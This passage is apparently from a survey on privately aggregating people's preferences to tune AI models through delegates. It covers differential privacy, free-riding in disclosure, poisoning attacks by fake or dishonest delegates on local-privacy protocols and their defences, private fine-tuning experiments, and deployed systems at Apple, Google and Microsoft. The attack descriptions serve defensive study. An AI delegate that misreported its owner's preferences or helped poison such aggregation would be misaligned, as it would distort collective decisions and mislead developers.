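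Their paper also shows that ordinary fine-tuning on pooled comparisons approaches a strategy-proof rule if people choose consistently and the training questions match those the model will later face. This is consistent with the findings of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who analysed methods that use the strength of each person's preferences and so reward exaggeration. The pooled data record only which answer each person picked. But the result applies to a model that reproduces the split in opinion. If the developer tunes the model to give the top-scoring answer every time, as in the Borda example, the incentive to misreport can return. Both papers assume that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features.

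Another approach is to pay people for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that can elicit truthful opinions even when nobody can check the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues say payments are often impractical. Payments would be especially awkward here because they could reveal something about the report.

### How much to tell a delegate

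An owner who never lies can still end up with a delegate that misrepresents her, because she has told it too little. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, treat this as a game between two owners. Each has a position θ on a single scale and decides how much to reveal. The delegate starts from μ, the AI model's prior assumption about people in general, and ends up on average at

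$$\theta'=\lambda\,\theta+(1-\lambda)\,\mu$$

The weight λ is 0 if the owner reveals nothing and 1 if she reveals everything. The penalty for revealing information rises steadily with λ and is infinite at λ = 1. The joint decision is the average of the two delegates' positions. Each owner tries to minimize the squared distance between the decision and her own position, plus her penalty.

This example uses the cost function from Chen and colleagues' simulations, with the model's default at 0 and the nurse's preference at 3. If the other owner prefers −3, both owners reveal enough to reach λ = 0.89. Their delegates take positions of about 2.7 and −2.7, and the decision is 0, the same compromise the owners would have reached in person. If the other owner also prefers 3, both reveal only enough to reach λ = 0.67. Both delegates then report 2, and the decision is 2, although both owners wanted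 3.

The difference comes from how the other owner's disclosure moves the average. An opponent who reveals more moves the decision away from what the nurse wants, so she has to reveal more to move it back. If an ally reveals more, the decision already moves in her favor, so she can reveal less. Since the ally reasons in the same way, the two of them end up with a worse decision than two opponents would. Chen and colleagues call this free-riding.

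The result means that owners will probably disclose the most on divisive subjects such as assisted dying, where a leak could also do the most harm. Disclosure will also be uneven, with people who hold unusual views giving up the most privacy to get an accurate delegate. An owner whose views are close to the model's default reveals nothing, because the default represents her well enough. Of two owners, the one further from the default always reveals at least as much as the other.

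Chen and colleagues mention privacy concerns only as one influence on the cost of revealing, not as a separate part of the model. But if better protection lowers that cost, their equations imply that owners will tell their delegates more. Protecting the reports could therefore make the delegate's memory, which that protection doesn't cover, even more sensitive.

The model has only two people, one dimension and an average. The use of an average matters because an ally's disclosure would affect the nurse differently under a median rule. The number of people probably matters even more. Among 10,000 owners, one person's disclosure barely moves the average, so if they minded disclosure as much as the two in the model, almost all of them would reveal nothing. Chen and colleagues leave larger groups to future work. Their model also lets owners withhold information but not lie, although averaging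 rewards exaggeration, as the doctor scale example showed.

### Noise magnifies false reports

Under randomised response, the aggregator scales up every report to correct for the coin tosses. At ε = 1, each "yes" adds about 1.6 votes to the corrected total and each "no" subtracts about 0.6. An honest supporter sends "yes" 73% of the time, so their report adds exactly one vote on average. A dishonest delegate skips the coin toss and always sends "yes", which adds about 1.6 votes every time. At ε = 0.05, the level the nurse needed for twenty questions, the delegate's "yes" adds about 20 votes.

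The table shows what happens if 100 of 10,000 delegates send "yes" for owners who would have said no. The shift and the standard error are in percentage points.

| Setting | Votes per dishonest "yes" | Shift from 100 of them | Standard error from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ε = 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| ε = 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, explain why this is a property of local privacy in general. A private report has to be almost independent of the owner's true answer, so even a large change in public opinion changes the reports only slightly. The aggregator must therefore react strongly to slight changes, including those that a cheat produces. Cheu and colleagues proved that if $c$ of $n$ participants are corrupt, no method in which each person sends a single report can guarantee an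 error smaller than the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{c}{n}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary noise and the second is the manipulation. They are equal when $c$ is the square root of $n$, which is 100 people out of 10,000 (1%) or 1,000 out of a million (0.1%). Larger votes are therefore vulnerable to a smaller fraction of cheats, at least if the organisers want to use the extra accuracy.

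Cheats can do more damage when the list of options is long. With $k$ options, they can distort the overall distribution of answers by about $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon$ times as much as they could by lying in an open survey. Once the corrupt share of participants reaches about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$, the aggregator may learn nothing useful from the result. At $\varepsilon = 1$, that share is roughly a fifth when participants choose among the 24 possible rankings of four answers, and 3% when they choose among a thousand candidate sentences. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the theory leaves out constants. Some simple methods come close to the best achievable resistance, but Cheu and colleagues found that popular ones do much worse.

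Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, tested targeted attacks on one synthetic and two real data sets. Fake users, who made up 5% of the total, promoted ten randomly chosen items. In all three data sets, all ten ended up among the fifteen items that the system identified as most popular. A developer who used such a system to learn which principles owners most often propose could receive a list written mostly by one small group.

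Stronger privacy made the attacks more effective when the task was to estimate how common each item was. But weakening privacy is not a reliable defence. *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2022) found attacks on estimates of averages and variances that work better when ε is large, meaning privacy is weaker.

### Catching the cheats

Cao and colleagues tried two defences. They rescaled the results so that no share was negative and all shares added up to 100%, and they searched for fake users whose reports had too much in common. On US census data, one reporting method initially gave the ten promoted items 158 percentage points more than their true combined share, an impossible result that rescaling cut to 46. Detection removed nearly all of the gain. With another reporting method, the attackers still gained 43 points after both defences. Detection was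 impossible for the extension of randomised response to several options described in the previous section, because each report is a single choice and a fake one looks like any other.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, developed a better detector. Against the attack that Cao and colleagues designed, it usually reached an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with 0.3 for the earlier detector. (The F1 score combines the share of fakes caught with the share of accusations that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) They then designed a stealthier attack, in which the fake reports imitate the statistical pattern of honest ones, and found the fake participants hard to identify. A different test still detected that an attack had happened, with 100% accuracy in almost all the settings they tried. The organiser can then adjust the result or run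 the vote again, but doesn't know whom to exclude.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical test can catch a participant who follows the procedure exactly and lies only about the answer. Such a participant gains no extra weight from the noise. Some of the tests also work less well when there are few options, and votes on an AI model's behaviour may well have only two or four.

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026), which studies a related problem in private statistics about social networks, calls it "intrinsically difficult" to detect compromised users from noisy reports alone. One defence it tested sometimes removed honest users who had unusually many connections. A filter for unusual reports about values could similarly exclude owners who sincerely hold unusual views.

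Where manipulation is a concern, Cheu and colleagues recommend secure multi-party computation, shuffling, or some way to verify that each device added its noise honestly. If a cryptographic system adds up the true votes and checks that each hidden input is valid, a false vote counts once, as it would in an open ballot. Shuffling alone is not a full defence. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (2026) explains that an organiser can't simply identify cheats in a trial run and exclude them from the real one, because cheats can behave well in the trial.

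### One person, fifty delegates

So far the number of cheats has been fixed, but one person may be able to create as many as they like. Cao and colleagues cite an older study in which phone-verified Google accounts sold for 3 to 50 cents each. At those prices, 500 fake owners, or 5% of 10,000, would cost $15 to $250.

An ordinary platform can look for fake participants by checking for accounts that always agree, write in the same style or send their answers at the same moment. Privacy technology removes much of this evidence. Random noise, if the fakes apply it, makes coordinated answers look less alike, a shuffler strips the names, and secure aggregation gives the aggregator only a sum. A cheat can also give the aggregator the same excuse the nurse can give her manager, that the recorded answer was a random error. The organiser therefore has to stop fake participants before they report.

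Proof-of-personhood schemes try to give each person exactly one credential. Some rely on identity documents, and others on existing members who vouch for newcomers. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises. Zero-knowledge proofs, like those in Buterin's proposal for blockchain votes, let the aggregator check a credential and reject a second vote on the same question without learning who cast the first.

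In return, people have to hand over a document, a body scan or a record of whom they know, and trust the issuer not to create credentials for people who don't exist. Each scheme also excludes some people, such as those who have no papers, refuse the scan or have few contacts. And a real person can still sell or lend a valid credential.

A credential also doesn't verify the software that votes on the person's behalf. Cheu and colleagues' bounds apply equally to invented participants and to real people with compromised devices. A company that hosted one in twenty delegates could do as much damage as the fake users in Cao and colleagues' experiments, even if every delegate had a real owner.

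## Training experiments: fine-tuning models on private preferences

The results so far are mostly mathematical, and many of them describe worst cases or very simple models. Researchers have also fine-tuned language models on privacy-protected comparisons to see how much the models still learn.

### An early test on moral dilemmas

The first attempts to combine moral views privately came before chatbots were common. In *Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas* (2019), Wang, Zhao and colleagues used votes on what a self-driving car should do when every option hurts somebody, such as hitting pedestrians or swerving and injuring its passengers. They learned each voter's moral preferences from the votes and averaged those preferences to settle such dilemmas. To protect privacy, either the aggregator added noise to the average or each voter added noise to their own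 preferences, at a privacy level they chose. Depending on the version, this protected a single vote or everything a voter had contributed. The researchers reported high accuracy on synthetic and real data.

This is close to the delegate proposal, since the questions were moral and the voters could add the noise themselves. But a car's dilemma can be described with a few countable features, such as the number of people at risk, and a short list of outcomes. Later researchers tuned language models, which is harder, and mostly did not study moral questions. The four recent studies below use summaries, film reviews and general chatbot answers.

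### Repairing noisy labels

The simplest way to tune a model privately is to apply randomised response to each comparison and train on the result. At ε = 1 this makes 27% of the labels wrong, and at ε = 0.1 it makes 47.5% of them wrong. Teku, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *PROPS*, try to repair some of the damage without looking at the true labels again. Their method has four steps:

1. Flip every label at random, as in randomised response, and split the comparisons into two halves.
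2. Tune a first model on the noisy first half. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.
3. Have this model predict which answer people preferred in each comparison of the second half.
4. Combine each prediction with the noisy label for the same comparison, and continue training on the combined labels.

Combining the two requires an estimate of how often the model's predictions are wrong. The method can calculate this from how often the predictions disagree with the noisy labels, because the labels' error rate is known. If the predictions and labels disagree 46% of the time at ε = 1, for instance, the model is wrong about 41% of the time.

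With only two sources, the noisy label and the first model's prediction, the best rule is to use whichever is wrong less often. When Teku and colleagues checked the first model against the true labels, it was wrong 41% of the time at ε = 0.1, so its predictions were more accurate than the noisy labels. The rule would then replace every label in the second half with a prediction. If the nurse's comparison fell in that half, her own report would have almost no effect. Her comparison would instead be labeled with a guess based on what people in the first half preferred, which is bad for anyone who disagrees with them.

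In this check, the noisy labels were more accurate than the first model at ε = 0.5 and above, and the rule would leave them unchanged. Yet some of the largest improvements appeared at these settings. Training in two stages may help in itself, or the first model may have been more accurate in other runs.

The experiments used three small models, with between 355 million and about a billion parameters, and data sets of general chatbot answers. GPT-4 compared the tuned models' answers on about 100 test prompts per data set. PROPS won or tied against plain randomised response on 47% to 72% of the prompts at ε = 0.1, and on 56% to 86% at ε = 0.5. Because these figures include ties, a score slightly above 50% could still mean more losses than wins. PROPS also did better than a standard private training method at ε = 0.1, but that method also protects the prompts and answers, which is harder. Teku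 and colleagues report no win rate against a model trained without noise, so it is unknown how much the privacy protection reduces answer quality.

The guarantee covers one choice, so twenty answers at ε = 0.1 each would bring an owner's total ε to 2. But every later step uses only the flipped labels, so delegates could flip the labels themselves and nobody else would need to see the true ones. The other three methods need either a trusted party to hold the raw comparisons or cryptography to replace that party.

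### Protecting all of one person's choices

If a developer writes the questions and the candidate answers, an owner needs to hide her whole set of choices. Zhang and colleagues protect that set with AUP-RLHF, the whole-person method whose theory appears in an earlier section.

The method removes outliers before it averages the users' changes to the reward model and adds noise. At each training step, it draws a batch of users and counts, for each user, how many others have similar changes. It keeps a user if at least two-thirds of the batch have similar changes, drops the user if fewer than half do, and decides at random in between. If the changes in the batch differ too much, training stops.

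The proof assumes that everyone's choices come from the same underlying preferences and differ only by chance, so an outlier is noise. Among the owners of delegates, however, an outlier could be a sincere dissenter, as with the filters for fake reports. In the theory, the permitted distance also shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons, so a dissenter who answers more questions is more likely to be dropped.

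Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, which they tuned to generate film reviews with a given sentiment and to summarise Reddit posts. The summary task used 50 comparisons from each of 1,800 users, and GPT-4 judged the tuned model against the original. At ε = 3, every private method they tried won less than half the time, so the tuning had made the model worse. AUP-RLHF's win rate with Gemma rose from 39% at ε = 3 to 63% at ε = 8.

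An ε of 8 is a weak guarantee, since it lets the odds about a person change by a factor of nearly 3,000. The method also loses its advantage at stricter settings. With 50 comparisons per person, it needed about a quarter as much noise as a simpler whole-person method at ε = 8, but slightly more at ε = 1. Of the four studies, this one protects what the nurse most needs to protect, but tuning on summaries helped only when the guarantee was loose. The result would probably be better with many more than 1,800 people, since central noise matters less in a larger group.

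### Protecting the prompt as well

Neither PROPS nor AUP-RLHF hides the prompt. That is reasonable if everyone gets the same questions, but a delegate might also report on its owner's real conversations with an AI model. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks about drugs for early-onset Parkinson's disease. Those details could identify the writer even without a name, so Cho and Sun's guarantee covers the full record (the prompt, both answers and the choice between them).

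The standard tool for protecting full records is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, it calculates how each record would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds enough noise to hide the largest change that remains. This works poorly when applied directly to a language model's preferences, because the change from one record can grow without limit as the probability the model gives an answer approaches zero. DP-SGD then has to shrink many of the changes, which distorts training.

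Cho and Sun avoid the problem by leaving the language model unchanged. They run each prompt and answer through Gemma-2B-IT, a small open chatbot, and use the 2,048 numbers in its final layer to represent the text. They then use DP-SGD to train a reward model that scores the text with a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. To answer a new question, the original Gemma generates several candidates and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This step doesn't use the private records, so it causes no further privacy loss.

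They trained the reward model on 32,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic data set in which crowdworkers judged how helpful and harmless chatbot answers were. On 8,000 other comparisons, it matched the human choice 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2, compared with 50% for guessing. Two methods that added noise while tuning Gemma itself reached only 52% to 53%, but they were scored using the probability the tuned model gave to each answer.

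Cho and Sun don't report the same reward model's accuracy without noise. Quadrupling ε improved accuracy by less than a point, so they think the limit comes mainly from the fixed features. If so, the noise added for privacy reduced accuracy only slightly here, but the method would have learned little about people's preferences even without it.

They also ran simulations in which the true preferences were known. With 1,000 comparisons at ε = 1 and the tuned model kept close to the original, their method achieved 57% of the possible improvement, while both rival methods left the model worse than it was before tuning. When the model could move further from the original, the better of the two rival methods did about as well as theirs.

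A reward model that only chooses among finished answers can't select one that the language model didn't generate. In one example, a user asks for the phone number of a company's chief executive. The reward model selected an invented number when it had two or four candidates, and a refusal only when it had eight or more. Similarly, the nurse's preference for an answer that states the local law on assisted dying would have no effect if none of Gemma's candidates stated it.

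### Artificial comparisons

In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) also protect full records, but they release artificial comparisons that developers can use to train any model. For each real comparison, their method, DPPrefSyn, encodes the prompt and the preferred answer as a list of 1,024 numbers, does the same with the rejected answer, and subtracts one list from the other to get a direction. People with similar tastes should produce similar directions. The method compresses these lists to 20 numbers each, sorts the comparisons into five clusters, and trains a small reward model on each cluster, adding noise at all three stages.

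It then takes prompts from a public data set and has an ordinary language model write five answers to each. For each prompt, it draws a cluster at random, with bigger clusters more likely to be drawn, and scores the answers with that cluster's reward model. The best and worst answers become a new comparison, unless their scores are too close. The artificial data contain none of the private prompts or answers.

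Gao and Yang used the result to tune Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the ones people had preferred in the original data. On HH-RLHF at ε = 2, its answers won 56.5% of the time. When they trained the model on the real comparisons without privacy protection, its answers won 38.7% of the time.

Much of DPPrefSyn's gain came from its artificial answers, which a stronger model, LLaMA-7B-chat, had written. On OpenAssistant, a data set of general chatbot conversations, ordinary private training won 6.1% of the time and DPPrefSyn 11.9%. When ordinary private training also used answers from LLaMA-7B-chat, its win rate rose to 9.5%, closing more than half of the gap.

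### The cost in quality

Running the same method with and without noise is a fairer way to measure how much privacy protection reduces performance. With DPPrefSyn, Pythia's win rate at ε = 2 was 1.1 percentage points lower than without noise on HH-RLHF, 1.3 points lower on OpenAssistant and 3.7 points lower on Reddit summaries. The table shows these results alongside those for the other three methods.

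| Method | What ε covers | ε tested | Largest model | Data | Loss against the same method without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROPS | One choice | 0.1 to 2 | About 1 billion parameters | Chatbot answers | No win rate given |
| AUP-RLHF | All of one person's choices | 3 and 8 | 7 billion | Film reviews, summaries | No figure in the text |
| Private reward model on Gemma | One full record | 0.5 to 2 | 2 billion | HH-RLHF | No figure given |
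| DPPrefSyn | One full record | 0.5 to 8 | 8 billion | Chatbot answers, summaries | 1 to 4 points at ε = 2 |

None of the methods protects both all of a person's prompts and all of their choices. The guarantees in the last two rows cover a whole person only if each person contributes just one record.

Direct training with DP-SGD sometimes reduces performance far more. On OpenAssistant at ε = 4, it lowered the win rate of Llama-3-8B from 59% to 46%, while two smaller models lost about 4 points each. Three models are too few to show whether larger models generally lose more, and all three are far smaller than the models a collective process would try to influence.

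It is also unclear how well these scores measure values. In one of Gao and Yang's tests, Qwen-3-4B won 87% of the time when another Qwen model had written the artificial answers, but 52% when a Llama model had written them. The human preferences were the same in both cases, and switching off the noise changed each figure by less than a point. The choice of model to write the answers therefore affected the results far more than the noise did. GPT-4o judged which answer was more helpful, so a fluent model could do well even if it ignored the nurse's views on assisted dying.

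The comparisons also differ from the reports that delegates would send. Many come from paid annotators who judged whether an answer was helpful or a summary was good. People probably disagree less about those questions than about whether a chatbot should offer a moral verdict, and the annotators had less to fear from having their answers exposed.

### Keeping the data on the device

In federated learning, the raw comparisons stay with the participants. Each participant trains a copy of the model on their own data and sends only the model changes to a server, which averages them. In *PluralLLM* (2025), Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki apply this to groups of users who jointly train a model that predicts their preferences. The model could also serve as a reward model. The researchers report slightly better alignment scores than with centralised training, and nearly the same fairness between groups.

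In a follow-up, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (2025), each group scores candidate answers locally and sends only the scores. The server can combine them by taking the average, lowest or highest score, or by adjusting each group's weight according to how well the model has served that group so far. Adjusting the weights gave the fairest results.

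Keeping comparisons on the device is no guarantee by itself, because the changes a participant sends back depend on them. A linear reward model like Cho and Sun's makes this easy to see. If φ(A) and φ(C) are the lists of numbers that describe answers A and C, a single training step on the nurse's preference for C moves the weights in the direction

$$\phi(C)-\phi(A)$$

If she had preferred A, they would have moved in exactly the opposite direction. A developer who wrote both answers knows both lists, so it could infer her choice from the change her delegate sent. To find her full ranking of four answers, it could compute the change each of the 24 possible rankings would produce and look for a match.

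A change based on a whole group's data reveals less about any one member, but it reveals the group's preferences to the server. To get a formal guarantee, participants have to add noise to what they send or to the sum. Secure aggregation can also hide the individual changes from the server. Cho and Sun leave preference data spread over many devices to future work.

### What a tuned model gives away

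Even if the aggregator is honest, someone could examine the finished model for traces of the training data. The usual test is a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a particular record was in that data. Its score, the AUC, is the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. A score of 50% is equivalent to guessing, and 100% is perfect. Teku and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Feng and colleagues, which found that models tuned with DPO are more vulnerable to such attacks than models tuned through a separate reward model.

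Gao and Yang ran the attack from that study on three DPO-tuned models, using 1,000 training records and 1,000 others from OpenAssistant. The attack scored between 65% and 74% on models tuned on the real data without noise, and between 62% and 70% on models tuned with DP-SGD at ε = 4. This small drop is consistent with the guarantee, because an ε of 4 still permits a score of about 98%.

The attack did no better than guessing on DPPrefSyn's artificial comparisons, even with the noise switched off, so replacing the real records was enough to stop this attack. Without noise, however, there is no formal guarantee, and a different attack might succeed, such as one aimed at the reward models that chose the artificial answers.

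The attack also reveals less than the nurse's manager would want to know. The attacker must already have the prompt, both answers and the choice, and learns only whether that record was in the training data. If thousands of owners compare the same answers, the nurse's record is identical to many others, so her presence is hard to detect. The risk is greater for text that only she could have written, such as a prompt about one of her patients.

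### How minority views fared

None of the four private-training studies measured how people with minority views fared. They report only win rates, average rewards or accuracy over all comparisons.

DPPrefSyn comes closest to addressing the problem, since its clusters are meant to preserve different kinds of preference. But it discards any cluster with less than a ninth of the comparisons, because the privacy calculation requires a guaranteed minimum size. If 10,000 owners contributed one comparison each, a cluster would need at least 1,112 comparisons, so the 50-member church from the earlier example could not form its own. Its comparisons would be discarded or placed in a bigger cluster whose reward model mostly reflected other people's preferences.

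Gao and Yang checked whether the clusters correspond to real differences. Their data sets don't record which groups the annotators belonged to, so they had GPT-4 simulate two kinds of annotator, one who preferred answers for primary-school pupils and one who preferred answers for doctoral students. The method separated them well, with 93% to 96% of each cluster coming from one kind. But they ran this test without noise, and the two kinds of annotator had opposite preferences on every prompt. Real groups may differ less often. A religious minority, for example, might agree with everyone else about most answers and differ only on questions about death.

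Cho and Sun train a single reward model for everyone and say that privately combining several reward models remains an open problem. The two federated studies scored groups separately, but keeping data local gave those groups no formal privacy guarantee.

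## Deployed systems: local differential privacy in consumer software

The training experiments reused existing data sets, so no participant relied on the experiments' privacy guarantees. Since 2014, companies have used local differential privacy to collect data from real people through browsers, phones and operating systems. These deployments show how companies choose ε in practice and handle people who report repeatedly.

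### Asking the same question every day

Google built RAPPOR, the first large commercial system of this kind, into its Chrome browser and has since retired it. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes how Google used the system to learn which homepages people had set, because malicious software often changes that setting without permission. About 14 million people who had agreed to share usage statistics took part each day.

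Adding fresh noise to each report gives little protection when a device reports daily. Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that if a device reports the true answer three-quarters of the time, and 75 of its 100 answers to the same question are "yes", the chance that the true answer is "no" is roughly one in $10^{24}$.

RAPPOR therefore adds noise twice. The browser turns the homepage's address into a pattern of 128 bits, randomises the pattern and stores the result. Every later report on that homepage adds fresh noise to this stored pattern. An observer who collects reports for years can average away the fresh noise, but recovers only the stored pattern, which is itself noisy. The fresh noise makes it harder to track the device by its stored pattern.

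Computer scientists call the reuse of a stored answer memoisation, and a delegate could do it too. It would toss the coin once for the nurse's view on moral verdicts, store the result, and send the same answer every week. This would protect her until her view changed. But the stored errors never average out, so repeating the survey with the same 10,000 owners would not make the estimate more accurate.

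Memoisation works less well for values that keep changing. Microsoft wanted to know how long people use each app on Windows, a number that differs slightly every day. Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*, developed a method in which each device sends a single bit. If the person used the app for a time $x$ out of a maximum $m$, the device sends a 1 with probability

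$$\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}+\frac{x}{m}\cdot\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

The same formula would suit a question with a scale. The nurse in an earlier example wanted the assistant to steer users towards a doctor with a strength of 2 out of 10. At ε = 1, her delegate would send a 1 about 36% of the time, and the delegate of an owner who wanted 10 would do so 73% of the time. The aggregator can work out the average from the share of ones, but not the median, and people can pull an average towards their view by exaggerating.

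To make memoisation work for changing numbers, each device rounds its value to one of a few widely spaced levels and stores one noisy bit for each level, so small daily changes rarely alter what it sends. The devices round at different, randomly chosen points, so the rounding errors cancel out across the population.

Ding and colleagues tested the rounding on 31 days of data from 3 million people. For each of two apps, more than 2 million people stayed at one level all month and so looked alike in the data. But between 1% and 5% of people had a pattern that at most one other person shared. The company could tell that these people's behaviour was irregular, but not what they had been doing.

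Ding and colleagues concede that memoisation violates differential privacy, because a changed response proves that the underlying value has changed. This seldom matters for app use, but if the nurse's delegate changed its answer in the week after a patient's death, the change could reveal more than the answer itself. As a partial remedy, Ding and colleagues flip each outgoing bit with a small probability, which blurs the date of the change.

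### What the settings allow

Companies describe their settings in scattered papers and blog posts. The table draws on *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, in which the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines collects these settings. Apple states its ε for each report a device sends, so he converted Apple's figures to cover everything a person sends for one feature in one day.

| System | What it collects | ε | What ε covers |
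|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, health | Most-used types of health data | 2 | One person's day |
| Apple, emoji | Most popular emoji | 4 | One person's day |
| Apple, lookup hints | Responses to search suggestions | 8 | One person's day |
| Apple, Safari | Websites that crash or drain the battery | 8 | One person's day |
| Apple, Safari | Sites where people mute or keep playing videos | 16 | One person's day |
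| Apple, QuickType | New words | 16 | One person's day |
| Microsoft, Windows | Time spent in apps | 1.672 | One person's six hours |

Apple's setting for health types allows an observer's odds to rise by a factor of up to 7.4 in a day. Someone who was 50:50 about which type of health data a person used could become at most 88% sure. For new words, the factor is about 8.9 million, so an observer who saw a one-in-a-million chance that a person typed a particular word could end up 90% sure. These are limits rather than typical results. Apple has a reason for the high setting for new words, since noise distorts results more when the list of possible answers is long. Even so, Apple's figures add up to a total ε of 54 a day for someone who uses all the features.

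Windows allows a factor of 5.3 for each six-hour period. If the privacy losses from four periods simply added up, the factor for a day would be about 800, though memoisation is meant to stop losses from accumulating when behaviour stays roughly the same.

These settings are much looser than those used in research. Khavkin and Toch, in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, surveyed 140 deployed configurations, converting ε to a daily figure for those that run continuously where they could. The median ε was 2.7 for companies and 5.8 for governments and non-profits, compared with 0.1 in a sample of academic work. A developer could therefore accurately describe a loose setting as normal industry practice.

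### A budget that refills overnight

Apple announced its system in 2016 without publishing ε. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) determined the settings by reverse-engineering the software and examining the data it sent. Each item had an ε of 1 or 2, which is ordinary in the research literature. But the software allowed a total ε of up to 16 a day across the four features Apple had first announced, with no lifetime limit.

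Unused allowance also carried over to later days. In one example from Tang and colleagues, a person types no emoji for 20 days and then types two in each of ten languages. The computer sends ten of them that day and ten the next, for a privacy loss of 10 each day. The settings permitted a daily maximum of 16, but one of the four features did not yet work on the Mac, so the real maximum there was 6. On the iPhone it was 14. In a test version of the next iPhone software, Tang and colleagues found that the daily maximum had risen by at least 29. They warned that Apple could weaken the protection in this way without anyone knowing.

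Apple's later *Differential Privacy Overview* acknowledges that many observations of one person could reveal something about their activity. Apple says it addresses this risk by strictly limiting how many reports each person sends and by attaching no identifiers to them. Omitting identifiers is meant to prevent anyone from linking reports from the same device and combining them.

In *Differential privacy, part 3*, the digital rights organisation Access Now accepted much of this but not the conclusion. It judged that even a malicious Apple employee would find it nearly impossible to learn much about one person. But it also pointed out that Apple kept data for up to three months, so one analysis could contain weeks of reports from the same person, and that Apple's paper did not refute the finding of unlimited privacy loss. Apple's defence depends on the company continuing to discard identifiers,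 whereas people turn to local differential privacy so that they don't have to rely on such promises. A promise may be enough for emoji data, but the nurse would need it to hold through court orders, changes of management and every later software update.

Access Now also criticised Google for giving each of the 135 measurements Chrome could report through RAPPOR its own permanent budget, even when two of them revealed the same fact. When a website offered to install an app, for example, the browser reported the site's address once when the offer appeared and again when the user dismissed it. Apple handled this better by giving related measurements a shared budget. Sharing budgets would matter a great deal for delegates, because the nurse's answers on hospice care, religious objections and moral verdicts all reveal much the same thing about her.

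### Publishing the settings

Google released RAPPOR's design and code from the start, but many later systems are harder to check. Google trained a safety classifier that controls the output of a language model on phones, using synthetic data generated with differential privacy, but according to Desfontaines it has not reported the privacy parameters. For an Android text-selection feature, Google gave ε only as "in the hundreds" and did not state the privacy unit. Khavkin and Toch likewise conclude that industry discloses too little.

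Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and two colleagues proposed a public registry of deployments in 2019. *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) announced a version run by OpenDP, an open-source software project based at Harvard. Visitors can compare systems by ε, privacy unit and other choices, and read the reasons for those choices where the deploying organisation has given them.

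The registry depends on voluntary disclosure. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) proposes three levels of transparency, the lowest of which doesn't require an ε. Sixteen practitioners tried a prototype with 21 deployments. They rated the more transparent deployments as better but worried that an entry could attract regulators or hostile scrutiny. Some also feared that popular but poor settings would become the standard. Editors would check that an entry is complete, but not whether the system protects people well.

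NIST may take over as host of the registry, as proposed in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Howarth, Altman and colleagues, 2025). Public comments on the proposal closed in December 2025. In a February 2026 talk, *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments*, Howarth (2026) gave August 2026 as the approximate date for a launch at NIST. OpenDP reported in March that the group was still revising the proposal. The NIST launch does not appear to have happened by December 2026, and OpenDP's version remains the working registry.

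In June 2026 the US Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST, barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to the statistics they publish. Dwork (2026) argues in *An American privacy emergency* that the permitted alternatives, mainly rounding and grouping, will make the statistics less useful, weaken privacy protection, or both. The order does not cover companies, but neither agency could now add noise to the results of a collective process before publishing them.

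### Hiding in a crowd of millions

Apple's critics measured the privacy loss from what each device sends. In Google's system for discovering new words typed in its Gboard keyboard app, privacy also depends on how the reports are processed after they leave the phone. Each report has a local ε of 10, which allows it to change an observer's odds about the user's data by a factor of up to about 22,000, so it offers little protection alone. For someone who sees only the combined result, Desfontaines lists a central ε of 0.32, which limits the change to a factor of about 1.4, with a one in ten billion allowance for failure.

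A yes-or-no question shows how both numbers can be true. At a local ε of 10, a phone sends a false answer about once in 22,000 reports, so anyone who sees a report with a name on it can assume it is almost certainly true. Among ten million phones, however, about 450 send false answers. Chance variation in those errors moves the total by about 21, which is enough to hide any one person's answer and gives a central ε of roughly 0.3. Finding new words is more complicated, but the protection still comes from the other participants' noise.

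This method needs a very large number of participants. If 10,000 delegates used a local ε of 10, probably none would give a false answer, and the total would contain no noise to protect individual answers. Each delegate would have to add more noise, as in the shuffling example in the theory section.

Gboard's ε covers a single word, and each person can contribute up to 60 words in 60 days. For someone who contributes all 60, the per-word ε values add up to about 19 under the central guarantee and 600 under the local one.

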